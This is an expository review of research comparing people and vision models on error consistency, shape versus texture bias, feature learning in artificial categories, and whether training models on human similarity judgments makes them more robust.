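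On the cue-conflict pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. CORnet-S, which its developers had called the best current model of the brain pathway for recognising objects, scored 0.066 with people, slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had quite different designs but scored 0.711 with each other, so they made much the same mistakes, which were very different from people's.

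Klein and colleagues (2025) interpret these scores more concretely in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the overlap. A score of 0.331 therefore roughly corresponds to one person copying a third of another's answers.

A difference in accuracy between two observers lowers the highest κ they can reach. In the 2020 experiment with silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the CNNs 54%. Two observers with those accuracies must disagree on at least 21% of the pictures. The agreement expected by chance is 0.52, so κ can't exceed (0.79 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.56, even if the network also makes every mistake the person makes. Two people who both score 75% could reach 1. Part of the gap in κ between human-human and human-machine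 pairs can therefore come from accuracy alone, and Klein and colleagues show that pairs of people in this kind of data are usually more closely matched in accuracy.

The scores are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that, even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for κ spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in a well-known benchmark. They re-analysed that benchmark, which compares 52 models with people on distorted pictures, by repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating the scores. People still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them, but each model's interval overlapped its neighbours', so the order of the models meant little. On Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been second in error consistency. Klein and colleagues recommend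 testing each observer on at least 1,000 pictures, hard enough to keep accuracy near 75%.

### Measuring difficulty by what people find hard

Whether a model errs like a person also depends on how hard the pictures are. Hardly anyone makes a mistake if they are very clear, and everyone guesses if they are badly distorted. Researchers used to set the difficulty by adjusting the amount of distortion, but it isn't obvious how much blur makes a picture as hard to recognize as a given loss of contrast does.

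In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) solve this by using human accuracy to measure how hard each distortion is. They took existing lab results for 14 sets of distorted pictures and converted each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out scores close to 100%. The difficulty score is the average logit on the distorted pictures minus the average on clear ones, divided by the standard deviation on the clear ones. For example, if people average 90% on clear pictures (a logit of about 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3) and 75% on blurred ones (a logit of about 1.1), the blur scores −3.7. Any other distortion that scores −3.7 is equally hard for people, even if it looks very different.

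Xu and colleagues then used a statistical clustering method to sort the conditions into four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, people did about as well as on clear pictures. At the hardest, they were guessing, so Xu and colleagues excluded that level. They compared 31 models with people at the two middle levels, using error consistency and a stricter measure of whether two observers who both mislabel a picture choose the same wrong label. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other.

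The models' ranking changed with the difficulty of the pictures. On moderately hard pictures, CNNs and models trained on both images and text made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate on clear pictures. On very hard pictures, the transformers were about as human-like as the image-and-text models, and the CNNs fell behind both. Under heavy blur or noise, the CNNs' error consistency with people was close to zero. Anyone who claims that one kind of network is more human-like than another therefore needs to say how hard the pictures were. The models also weren't all trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to architecture.

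No model agreed with people as closely, overall, as people agreed with each other. This is more telling because a model could in principle exceed that level of agreement, which researchers often call a ceiling. Suppose each person gives the most common answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, independently of everyone else. Two people will then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, whereas a model that always gave the most common answer would agree with each of them 80% of the time.

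People agreed less with each other as the pictures got harder. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion makes certain pictures mislead everybody in the same way, as when a blurred dog looks like a bear. Under heavier distortion, the mistakes vary more from person to person.

### Which people set the standard?

The main cue-conflict experiment had ten participants aged 20 to 29, who received €10 an hour or course credit. Xu and colleagues' difficulty scale uses four people per condition. Larger samples are not always much broader. For a visual search experiment in *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,250 people with an average age of 44, all living in one of six English-speaking countries.

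In 2010 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues argued that psychologists rely too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. If perception varies between societies, a model that matches students in Germany might not match people elsewhere. The most famous evidence that it does vary comes from the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but the one ending in backwards arrowheads, whose fins spread out beyond the line, looks longer than the one ending in ordinary arrowheads.

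In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed the Müller-Lyer figure to people in more than a dozen societies. Students in Evanston, Illinois, saw a strong illusion, while San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa seemed hardly to see it. *Culture and Perception, part II* explains that researchers usually measured the illusion's strength by how much people adjusted one line to make it look as long as the other. Segall and colleagues proposed that people who grow up among rectangular rooms are more easily fooled because they learn to interpret the fins as the corners of walls.

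Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly wrong. Animals from a range of habitats are susceptible to the illusion, and so are people who were born blind and later gained sight. The illusion also works by touch. The statistics of natural scenes without buildings are enough to produce it. It also works with curved lines or, as Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* notes, with dots.

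These arguments are strong evidence against carpentry as the cause of the illusion. They are weaker evidence against cultural variation, because everyone might see the illusion but some more strongly than others. Amir and Firestone find the original studies inconsistent on that question. In 1901 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that Murray Islanders in the Torres Strait saw a weaker illusion than English adults. But in 1905 he found that the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the forests of southern India, saw a stronger illusion than any other group he tested, including the English. He also worried that people had understood the task differently or that something had been lost in translation.

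Researchers still disagree about how much culture influences vision. Some have since compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. They report profound differences across a larger set of illusions and reject the view that culture has little influence.

If Amir and Firestone are right, a narrow sample might be enough for a test that depends on very basic vision. But judging the length of a line is different from deciding that a cat with elephant skin is a cat, and evidence about one may not apply to the other. The 95.9% figure comes from ten young adults, and we won't know whether it applies more widely until someone runs the cue-conflict test in many societies.

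### When people disagree about what goes together

People from similar backgrounds also disagree, especially when a question has no correct answer. In one common task, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Given a lemon, a tennis ball and an apple, one person may pick the apple because the other two are yellow, and another may pick the tennis ball because it isn't a fruit. Researchers use these choices to measure representational alignment, which is how closely the similarities between a model's internal representations of items match the similarities people judge. Some researchers also train models on these choices.

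THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects, has about 4.7 million of these choices. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used a subset in which 30 people judged the same 1,000 sets of three. They predicted each person's choices from the majority choice of the others. The predictions were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A model that had learned the majority view perfectly would therefore still seem wrong on about a third of individual choices.

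Some of that disagreement is probably carelessness, and some of it comes from people using different features. If people are just careless, the majority answer is a good estimate of what they all see. But if some go by colour and others by category, a model that goes by colour is using a feature that many people use, even when its answer is scored as wrong for differing from the majority's.

The choice of people matters even more when a task requires expertise. Most people don't know how to diagnose pneumonia from a chest X-ray, so they have no rule for a model to copy. Yet Bell and Wang write "a physician (or human)", as if the two were interchangeable, when they describe the complaint that a pneumonia detector does not read an X-ray as a person would.

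How ordinary people recognise objects can be a misleading guide to which features a specialist task requires. Removing colour barely affected people's performance in Burgert and colleagues' experiment with everyday objects. But pathologists stain tissue so that its parts show up in different colours, and dermatologists look at the colour of a mole. A test based on that experiment would have made the medical networks that depended on colour look suspicious, even though they were using a feature that experts use. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning from researchers who studied skin lesions that pushing such models towards shape may do harm.

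Even experts' judgments can't serve as a standard until someone decides how the experts should work. In most of the picture experiments, people see each picture briefly and then see visual noise, because the CNNs they are compared with process a picture in a single pass. A radiologist may look at an X-ray for much longer and compare it with an earlier one. A model that matched her first impression might use quite different features from the ones she relied on for her final report.

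### Matching answers can hide different features

A match between a model's answers and people's doesn't prove that the model uses the same features as people, even when researchers have chosen the right people and collected enough data. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann point out that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy.

Xu and colleagues found that CNNs made fairly human-like mistakes on moderately distorted pictures, but the resemblance largely disappeared when the distortion was severe. One explanation they offer is that texture and shape usually go together, so a network that relies on one can fail on many of the same pictures as a person who relies on the other. The errors would then match without shared features. They also suggest that people may use texture too when a picture is only moderately unclear, in which case the features did overlap.

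Some pictures are also hard for any observer. Zhang and colleagues had people and three small multimodal models, which take both images and text, look for a yellow square or cube among up to 255 other objects. The models tended to make more errors in the conditions where people did, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation between people's response times and the models' errors was 0.91. Taken alone, these correlations suggest that the models search as people do.

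People and the models made different kinds of error. People took longer when the target was missing, except in the easiest searches, and they were usually right that it was missing. The models tended to give the same answer whether or not the target was there. When the target differed from the other objects only in lacking a surface texture, the models almost never reported a target that wasn't there, but they missed about half of the targets in the largest displays. In another condition they mostly answered "present". A correlation across conditions can't reveal this difference, because it shows only which searches are hard, and crowded displays of similar objects are hard for nearly any system. These were lightweight models from 2025, so stronger models may not have the same biases, but the correlation would still be weak evidence that a model searches as people do.

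Avitan and Golan tested how often a comparison identifies the right model when they already knew which model was right. A network represents each picture as a list of numbers. To compare networks with people, researchers often multiply each network's numbers by a grid of adjustable weights, chosen so that the resulting similarities best predict people's odd-one-out choices. For a network that represents each picture with 1,000 numbers, the grid has a million weights.

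They fitted 20 networks to the human choices in this way. To test the method, they used one network to generate artificial choices with as much random variation as the human ones. They then fitted all 20 networks to these artificial choices from scratch and checked which best predicted new choices from the same source. If the method worked, the network that generated the choices would predict best. They repeated this with each network as the source and 30 samples of data per source, making 600 trials for each amount of data.

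Guessing would find the right network 5% of the time. The method, which picks the best-fitting network, did much better and improved with more data, but its accuracy levelled off below 80% even with millions of choices. The mistakes were systematic, with some networks tending to fit best even on data that others had produced. The main reason for the mistakes is that the adjustable weights reshape each network's similarities, which makes different networks harder to tell apart. Allowing less adjustment makes the networks easier to identify, but then they predict people's choices less well.

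Real studies face a harder problem because the data come from human brains, which are not among the candidate models. The network that predicts people best might share their features, or it might just be the easiest to adjust to fit the data. Cue-conflict and suppression experiments give better evidence about features because the researcher changes one feature and observes the effect, although no one has yet changed texture without affecting anything else.

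A mismatch between people and a model is also hard to interpret. An adult has seen cats move, from many angles and in different lighting, while ResNet-50 learned from still photographs. If they disagree about the cat with elephant skin, the cause may be a difference in how they learn or just in what they have seen. Some researchers therefore teach people and networks the same invented objects.

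## Given the same data, do people and models learn the same features?

If people favour shape only because it has worked best in their experience, they should switch to another feature in a task where it works better, but if the preference comes from how they learn, they should keep using shape.

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) set people and a neural network the same task, with five categories of artificial objects. Each object was made of 30 to 55 small coloured patches that formed five straight segments on a white background. Each category had its own shape, meaning the arrangement of the segments, and a second feature that also identified it. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the location of one patch of a particular colour, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object. Other details varied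 at random, so only the shape and the second feature identified the category.

Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. In each of 300 trials, they saw an object for one second, chose a category and found out the right answer. They took a test after every 60 trials. The network was a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The team trained it further on 2,000 of the artificial images until its error stopped falling. Two other CNNs gave the same pattern of results.

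The tests used four kinds of new objects. Suppose category 1 objects have shape A and a red segment, and category 2 objects have shape B and a blue segment. A "Both" object has shape A and a red segment, as in training. A "Conflict" object has shape A and a blue segment. A "Shape" object has shape A but no colour that indicates its category. A "Non-shape" object has a red segment, but its segments are scattered. An answer counted as correct if it matched the shape or, for Non-shape objects, the second feature (here, colour). Accuracy on any one kind of object reveals little, so it has to be compared across all four to tell which feature a person or model learned.

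| Feature learned | Both | Conflict | Shape | Non-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second feature | high | low | low | high |
| Both features | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

### What an unbiased learner would do

Malhotra and colleagues also calculated how a learner with no preference among features would answer. If a feature has K possible values, and one of them has appeared in N_k of a category's N examples, this "ideal inference model" estimates that value's probability in the category as (N_k + 1) / (N + K). For a new object, it multiplies the probabilities of the object's feature values within each category and compares the results across categories.

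Suppose the second feature is the colour of the whole object, with five possible colours, and the model has seen 60 examples of each category. All 60 examples of category 1 were red, so the probability of red is 61/65 in that category and 1/65 in each of the others. The same probabilities apply to the shape of category 1. A Conflict object with the shape of category 1 and the colour of category 2 therefore fits both categories equally well, and the model gives each a probability of 61/125, or about 49%. The model does well on Shape and Non-shape objects because it has learned both features.

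In another version of each experiment, only 80% of the training images had a meaningful shape. In the other 20%, the segments were scattered, so only the second feature revealed the category. Someone who relied on shape and guessed when there was none could get 80% + (20% × 1/5) = 84% of the training images right, compared with 100% for someone who used the second feature. The ideal learner still uses both features, because shape indicates the correct category whenever it is present.

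### People kept to shape

When both features were perfectly reliable, people learned the task reasonably well, with average accuracy on Both objects ranging from 70% to 89% across the four experiments. When the second feature was the patch, the segment colour or the patch size, they learned the shape but apparently nothing else. They did about as well on Conflict and Shape objects as on Both objects, but scored only 20% to 24% on Non-shape objects, where guessing gives 20%.

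ResNet-50 did well on Both and Non-shape objects but was at or below chance on Conflict objects, so it mostly followed the second feature. It did learn something about shape in three of the four experiments. Because the two features were equally reliable, ResNet-50's preference for the second also differed from what the ideal learner would do.

The difference grew when only 80% of the training images had a shape. ResNet-50 came to rely almost entirely on the second feature, which worked for every training image. People still did not pick up that feature when it was the patch, segment colour or patch size, scoring between 18% and 24% on Non-shape objects.

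People did use the colour of the whole object. When shape and colour were equally reliable, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was more reliable, 7 relied mainly on shape and 18 on colour, though with 25 people in each version, this shift could be due to chance. Almost every individual learned just one feature, and nobody switched during the experiment. Only the group average looked as if people had learned both features, as the ideal learner does.

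### Without any shape to use

Shape may have distracted people from features they could otherwise have learned. To test this, Malhotra and colleagues scattered the segments in every image and gave new groups of ten people 500 training trials each. Accuracy was 98.7% when the whole object's colour indicated the category and 52.4% when patch size did. People did no better than guessing with the colour of one segment (21.5%) or the single patch (17.5%), whereas ResNet-50 learned all four features.

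The team then told new participants which feature to look for, showed them two examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered more money. People still couldn't learn to use the patch or the segment colour.

Malhotra and colleagues suspect that this difficulty lies in memory. To discover that red segments mark category 1, a person has to remember the five segment colours in one object, compare them with those in earlier objects of the same category, and do this for five categories at once. A network can accumulate such evidence in its weights over thousands of images. Eyesight doesn't explain the difficulty. In a pilot study, people saw one patch highlighted, then pointed to the same place on a second image after a blank screen, and were typically off by only a quarter of a patch's width.

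ResNet-50 was also trained on its images many times, while people had a few hundred brief looks. That makes the comparison of final accuracy unfair, but it probably doesn't explain the difference in preference, because when the second feature was more reliable, the network favoured it from early in training.

### A shape bias that didn't last

The team next tried a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, which encourages a network to use shape. It did better on Shape objects than the ordinary network. But when the second feature was more reliable than shape, it too followed the second feature, even when the researchers froze all but the last of its 50 layers. The frozen layers evidently still carried information about the other features, which the last layer could learn to use.

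Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the human and network biases have different sources. Networks learn whatever features are useful in the current data, while people's existing biases and mental limits constrain what they learn next. People and networks clearly behave differently, but this does not show that the human bias is inborn. Someone who has relied on shape for thirty years has little reason to stop after 300 trials in which shape, when present, always indicated the right answer. Malhotra and colleagues also cite evidence that intensive teaching can create a shape bias in very young children. People may well learn the bias from experience and then hold on to it in a way that these networks do not.

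### Why one cue can crowd out another

Psychologists have long studied how animals and people choose among cues that predict the same thing. *Selectivity in associative learning* (Boddez, Haesen and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which Leon Kamin taught rats that a white noise meant an electric shock. He then played the noise together with a new light before each shock. The light predicted the shock perfectly, but the rats learned little about it, an effect called blocking.

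Overshadowing is similar, except that animals haven't already learned about either cue. If a noise and a light appear together before each shock, animals respond less to each cue than if that cue alone had preceded the shock.

The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of such learning, explains both effects by assuming that animals learn only from surprises. On each trial, the strength V of every cue that is present changes by

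ΔV = rate × (outcome − total strength of the cues present).

Suppose the outcome is 1 when a shock occurs. If the noise already has a strength of 1, it fully predicts the shock, so the light gains no strength. If the two cues start together at zero, and the loud noise has a learning rate of 0.4 and the dim light a rate of 0.1, their strengths end up at 0.8 and 0.2. Learning stops there because the two cues together fully predict the shock.

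Neural networks also learn by reducing error, so once one feature accounts for the labels, little error remains to drive them to learn another. Which feature is learned depends partly on how easily the learner can extract it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this a feature's availability and finds that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. On this account, people and ResNet-50 may have learned different features partly because the features that are easy to extract differ between them.

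Blocking, with shape in the role of the noise, fits the human results only loosely. Kamin's rats had learned that a particular noise meant a shock, while Malhotra's participants had never seen these shapes before and knew at most that shape is usually worth attending to. Blocking also cannot explain why people failed when there was no shape to compete with.

Other research on blocking fits those failures better. Boddez and colleagues review studies in which people spent less time looking at a blocked cue, and others in which a distracting second task weakened blocking. The distraction result suggests that people sometimes ignore a cue because they reason that it has no effect. For example, if adding the light makes the shock no stronger, the light probably isn't causing it. This reasoning takes effort and memory, as does tracking five segment colours.

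Blocking is also less dependable than textbooks suggest. Seraganian (2022) discusses a team that failed to reproduce it in 15 experiments, though he blames their methods. Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) had people classify pictures without telling them that earlier pictures predicted later ones. People learned these links without trying, and a picture that was already a reliable predictor did not block learning about a new one.

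### Children, chatbots and a robot arm

Newer studies also test learners other than adults and CNNs. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a CNN. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category. The learners saw six pairs of objects, with category labels on one, three or all six. The table gives the average proportion correct when the pairs made the relevant feature easy to spot.

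| Defining feature | Children, one labelled pair | Network, one labelled pair | Children, six labelled pairs | Network, six labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Pattern | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With one label, children scored perfectly on shape while the network was near chance, but the network did better on size. When the pairs also differed in irrelevant ways, children scored only 0.48 on size even with all six labels, while the network scored 1.00. Their training wasn't quite the same, though, because on unlabelled pairs the network still received a signal for whether the objects belonged to the same category, whereas the children heard only "Look at these!"

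Vision-language models, which handle both images and text, can learn a category from a few examples in a prompt without changing their weights. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*. In one task, the models were given a green cube labelled "dax" and a yellow sphere labelled "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. They had a moderate overall bias towards shape, usually stronger when the examples were pictures than when they were descriptions. Mentioning colour before shape in the descriptions made the models more likely to go by colour, so a model's preference among features can depend on wording.

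Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared five vision-language models with 30 people in *Would you still call this Dax?* They gave an object a made-up name, altered it step by step, and asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the name still applied. For both people and models, removing parts, adding parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings far more than changing the colour. But by the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. Part of the gap may come from a tendency to agree. When the researchers showed one of the models two completely different objects, it still gave a 6 in 30% of cases. Most of the models were small or dated, so newer ones may be more discriminating.

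Neither study made another feature more reliable than shape, the step that separated people from networks in *Feature blindness*. But there is some evidence that models with broad earlier training bring lasting preferences to a new task. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model finds what a few examples have in common by using earlier knowledge of which features tend to be useful. That is closer to how Malhotra's participants behaved than to how ResNet-50 did.

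*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a result similar to blocking. Researchers further trained OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, on images with a coloured square in the corner. Each task had its own colour, so the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. When the square and the instruction later disagreed, the model followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task that matched the square only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the other model. It had learned almost nothing from a perfect cue, apparently because it already knew how to use instructions. So not all neural networks are as adaptable as ResNet-50.

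### Protection or blindness?

Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the human bias may help explain why people cope better than CNNs with distorted pictures. A detail like a coloured patch in one spot can correlate with a category by accident, as the hospital did with pneumonia, and a learner that can't pick up such details won't be misled by them.

Another possible explanation is that people miss good cues without noticing. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, describe a "learning trap" that selective attention can cause. Suppose berries are poisonous only if they are both red and spotted. Someone who falls ill after eating one may decide to avoid all red berries, and will then never find out that the plain red ones are safe. *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* reports two experiments with 316 people, in which those who had settled on an overly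 simple rule were also unlikely to notice when the true rule changed. Malhotra's participants were less exposed to this trap, because they got feedback on every training trial whatever they chose.

The feature-blindness experiments can't settle which reading is right, because they don't specify what the categories are. Suppose the objects are machine parts from five factories, and the coloured patch is a paint mark. If a factory changes its paint, people who go by shape will still sort the parts correctly, but the network will fail. Now suppose the objects are leaves, the categories are diseases and the patch is a lesion. Shape correlated with disease only because the leaves with each disease came from a different species. The network will do better than people on leaves from other species. The training images could be identical in both cases. Conflict objects don't help either, because counting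 the shape-based answer as right was only a scoring choice.

The experiments without shape count somewhat against the idea that people were being sensibly cautious. A cautious learner might ignore an odd patch while a familiar feature is available, but should use the patch once a trustworthy source says it matters. People couldn't do this even with more time and pay, which looks like a limit on memory. Such a limit could still protect them from accidental cues, but it would also keep them from using reliable cues of the same kind.

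## Does learning human-like features make models more robust?

A hospital choosing between two finished pneumonia detectors might ask whether the more human-like one is more likely to be robust, meaning that it stays accurate when conditions change. The answer can be yes even if human-likeness doesn't make detectors robust, as long as the two usually occur together. A developer deciding how to train a detector needs to know whether making it more human-like would make it more robust. Comparing existing models can help the hospital, but it can't answer the developer's question, because the more human-like models may also have had more training data or a better design. The developer would need an experiment that makes one model more human-like and keeps everything else the same.

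### Teaching models to pick the odd one out

The strongest result from such an experiment comes from Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They suspected that vision models are good at grouping very similar things, such as breeds of dog, but miss broader groupings, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One standard classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, because the pictures shared a texture, colour or background.

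Their method, AligNet, starts from the odd-one-out choices in THINGS. These cover only 1,854 pictures, so the team first used them to build a "teacher" that could judge new pictures as people would. They started with SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match images with text, which represents each picture as a list of 1,152 numbers. The similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their lists. The team then looked for a matrix W and a vector b that would bring these similarities closer to people's choices when each list x was replaced with Wx + b.

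To compare the teacher with people, the team converted its similarities into probabilities. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a lemon and an apple, 1 for the lemon and a tennis ball, and 0 for the apple and the tennis ball. Raising e to each of these powers gives 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which total 11.1. The probability that the lemon and the apple belong together, leaving the tennis ball as the odd one out, is 7.4/11.1, or 67%. The probability of being the odd one out is 24% for the apple and 9% for the lemon. Training adjusted W and b until these probabilities were close to an estimate of how people's choices would split, so the teacher also learned which sets people find ambiguous. Its accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of 66.67% that the team estimated from how often people agree.

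The teacher could now rate the similarity of as many pictures as the team wanted. They used these ratings to sort the 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs into clusters, then drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. In a process called distillation, they trained several other models, the "students", to imitate the teacher's probabilities for each set. A penalty for moving too far from their original weights helped the students keep what they had already learned.

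The students became more human-like. The team asked 473 people to judge new sets of three. On sets from broadly different categories, the models matched the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% after it. A typical person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares nine AligNet models with their originals and finds that the retrained ones also better predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects.

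They also did better on three practical tests. In the first, the team froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its representations, using one labelled example of each class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten image collections, and one model's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. The second test used different members of the same category for training and testing. A model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. Every kind of model improved. The third test used ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that models tend to misclassify but people find easier. All the models improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

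### Where the gains came from

Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers worked, announced that correcting the differences between models and people made the models more robust. But the student models had also learned from a stronger teacher model, which might have helped them even without human judgments. In the study's preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) checked this by repeating the procedure with the original teacher, which had not yet learned from people.

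Most of the one-shot gain remained. Students of the human-trained teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, a difference that was statistically significant but small. These comparisons covered only one-shot accuracy, so they don't show how much of the gain on ImageNet-A came from human judgments.

The human judgments had a much larger effect on which features the models used. The team looked for pairs of pictures that one version of a student treated as much more alike than the other version, and asked 49 people how similar the contents were. Every participant agreed more with the version that had learned from human judgments. Its similarity scores had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with −0.12 for the other version, which seemed to rely on things like colour and style. Although the two versions used quite different features, this made little difference to how well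 the students learned from one example.

Category structure seems to have mattered more. Students did consistently worse when the team drew the sets of three at random, which meant a set rarely contained two pictures of the same kind of thing. But when two pictures in each set shared an ImageNet label, the students did almost exactly as well as with the teacher's clusters. ImageNet's labels also come from people, but they are much simpler than millions of similarity judgments, and developers already have them.

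The test with different breeds of dog especially favours AligNet, because the teacher's judgments contain the kind of grouping it tests, such as poodles with Dalmatians. A network that started with random weights and learned only from those judgments did about as well as the other students on two of the four versions of this test, but it reached only 27% on one-shot ImageNet classification, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Still, the human judgments probably contributed something to the breed results. The teacher model had no stronger model to learn from, yet it also improved when the team trained it on the judgments it had produced after learning from people.

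Training students directly on the THINGS choices usually made them worse at one-shot classification. These students also predicted people's choices less well than the AligNet students did, apparently because they had overfitted to the small set of images. People's judgments were therefore useful only after the teacher had extended them to many more images.

The benefits also depended on the model and the kind of test. The average gain across all models was 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, 1.8 on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures, and 1.4 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The SigLIP students became slightly worse at the last two. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing on the out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet and sometimes got worse. Larger ImageNet classifiers gained more than smaller ones, so size alone doesn't explain SigLIP2's results. Captions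 use human categories, so a model trained on a huge number of captioned images may already have learned most of the category structure that AligNet adds.

### A U-shaped relationship

Other researchers have compared existing models instead of retraining them. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) begins with a theoretical argument about a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob. Alice sees a new animal that Bob can't see, and she helps him place it among the animals they both know by answering questions such as "Is it more like the cat than the horse?"

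Each answer is one bit of information. If Bob would judge every comparison as Alice does, the number of answers he needs grows with d log n, where n is the number of animals they both know and d is the number of dimensions in which they represent them. If he would sometimes judge differently, her answers are like messages sent over a noisy line. Let ε be the probability that an answer is the wrong way round from Bob's point of view. The useful information in each answer is then

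C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and Bob needs about 1/C times as many answers. If ε is 0.1, he needs 1.9 times as many, and if it is 0.3, he needs 8.4 times as many. At 0.5 her answers tell him nothing. But at 0.9 he again needs only 1.9 times as many, because he can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, in which models learn best from a few human-labelled examples if they agree with people either very often or very rarely.

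Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people to measure how human-like each model was. The most and least human-like models learned better from a few examples than those in the middle. The table gives average accuracy on three out-of-distribution tests for the five most human-like models, the five closest to the average and the five least human-like. Human-likeness here is the correlation between the models' similarity scores and people's.

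| | Most human-like | Closest to average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

They conclude that human alignment is often a "sufficient, but not necessary" condition for learning from limited data, being robust and generalising well. The results for the least human-like models support the "not necessary" part, since these models did much better than models of average human-likeness.

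The groups of five make the relationship look stronger than it is across all 491 models. After controlling for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the correlation between a model's distance from average human-likeness and its accuracy on these three tests was only 0.17 to 0.24, which accounts for about 3% to 6% of the remaining variation. Human-likeness predicted more of the variation in learning from a single example, about 20%.

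The theory may not be the right explanation for the curve either. It puts the bottom of the U where a model agrees with people on half of all comparisons, but the statistical test set it at the average alignment of the 491 models. According to the theory, a very un-human-like model learns well because it reliably gets people's judgments backwards and can correct for this. The models in one family, BEiT, all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, but they seem more likely to have found useful features of their own than to have learned human similarities in reverse.

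"Sufficient" is also too strong a conclusion to draw from a comparison across models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths noticed that training first on a larger version of ImageNet tended to improve both human-likeness and learning from few examples, as did distillation. Some of the correlation between the two may therefore be spurious, meaning that the training method improved both. Robustness may also make models more human-like. *Beginning with You* (2025) describes research in which image-and-text models trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to images matched human similarity judgments better, even though they weren't trained on those judgments.

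A hospital could still use the correlation to choose between models, but only if its images resemble those used to measure human-likeness. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured human-likeness on pictures of everyday objects. Their scores predicted few-shot learning less well for small grey pictures of clothing, and even less well for handwritten digits. They add that in fields such as protein folding and drug design, a model should match the laws that govern the system, because human representations may not help.

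### Looking where people look

Another way to make a model more human-like is to train it to use the parts of a picture that people use. Thomas Fel and colleagues did this in 2022 with a method called the neural harmonizer, which *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) summarises. It uses an importance map for each ImageNet photograph, showing which parts people judged important for recognising the object. Researchers can make a similar map for a network by calculating how much its answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training then penalises the network for wrong labels and for a map that differs from the human one.

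Fel and colleagues found that networks could learn to match the human maps and remain accurate. Imitating people therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but a network that is accurate on ordinary photographs can still fail when conditions change.

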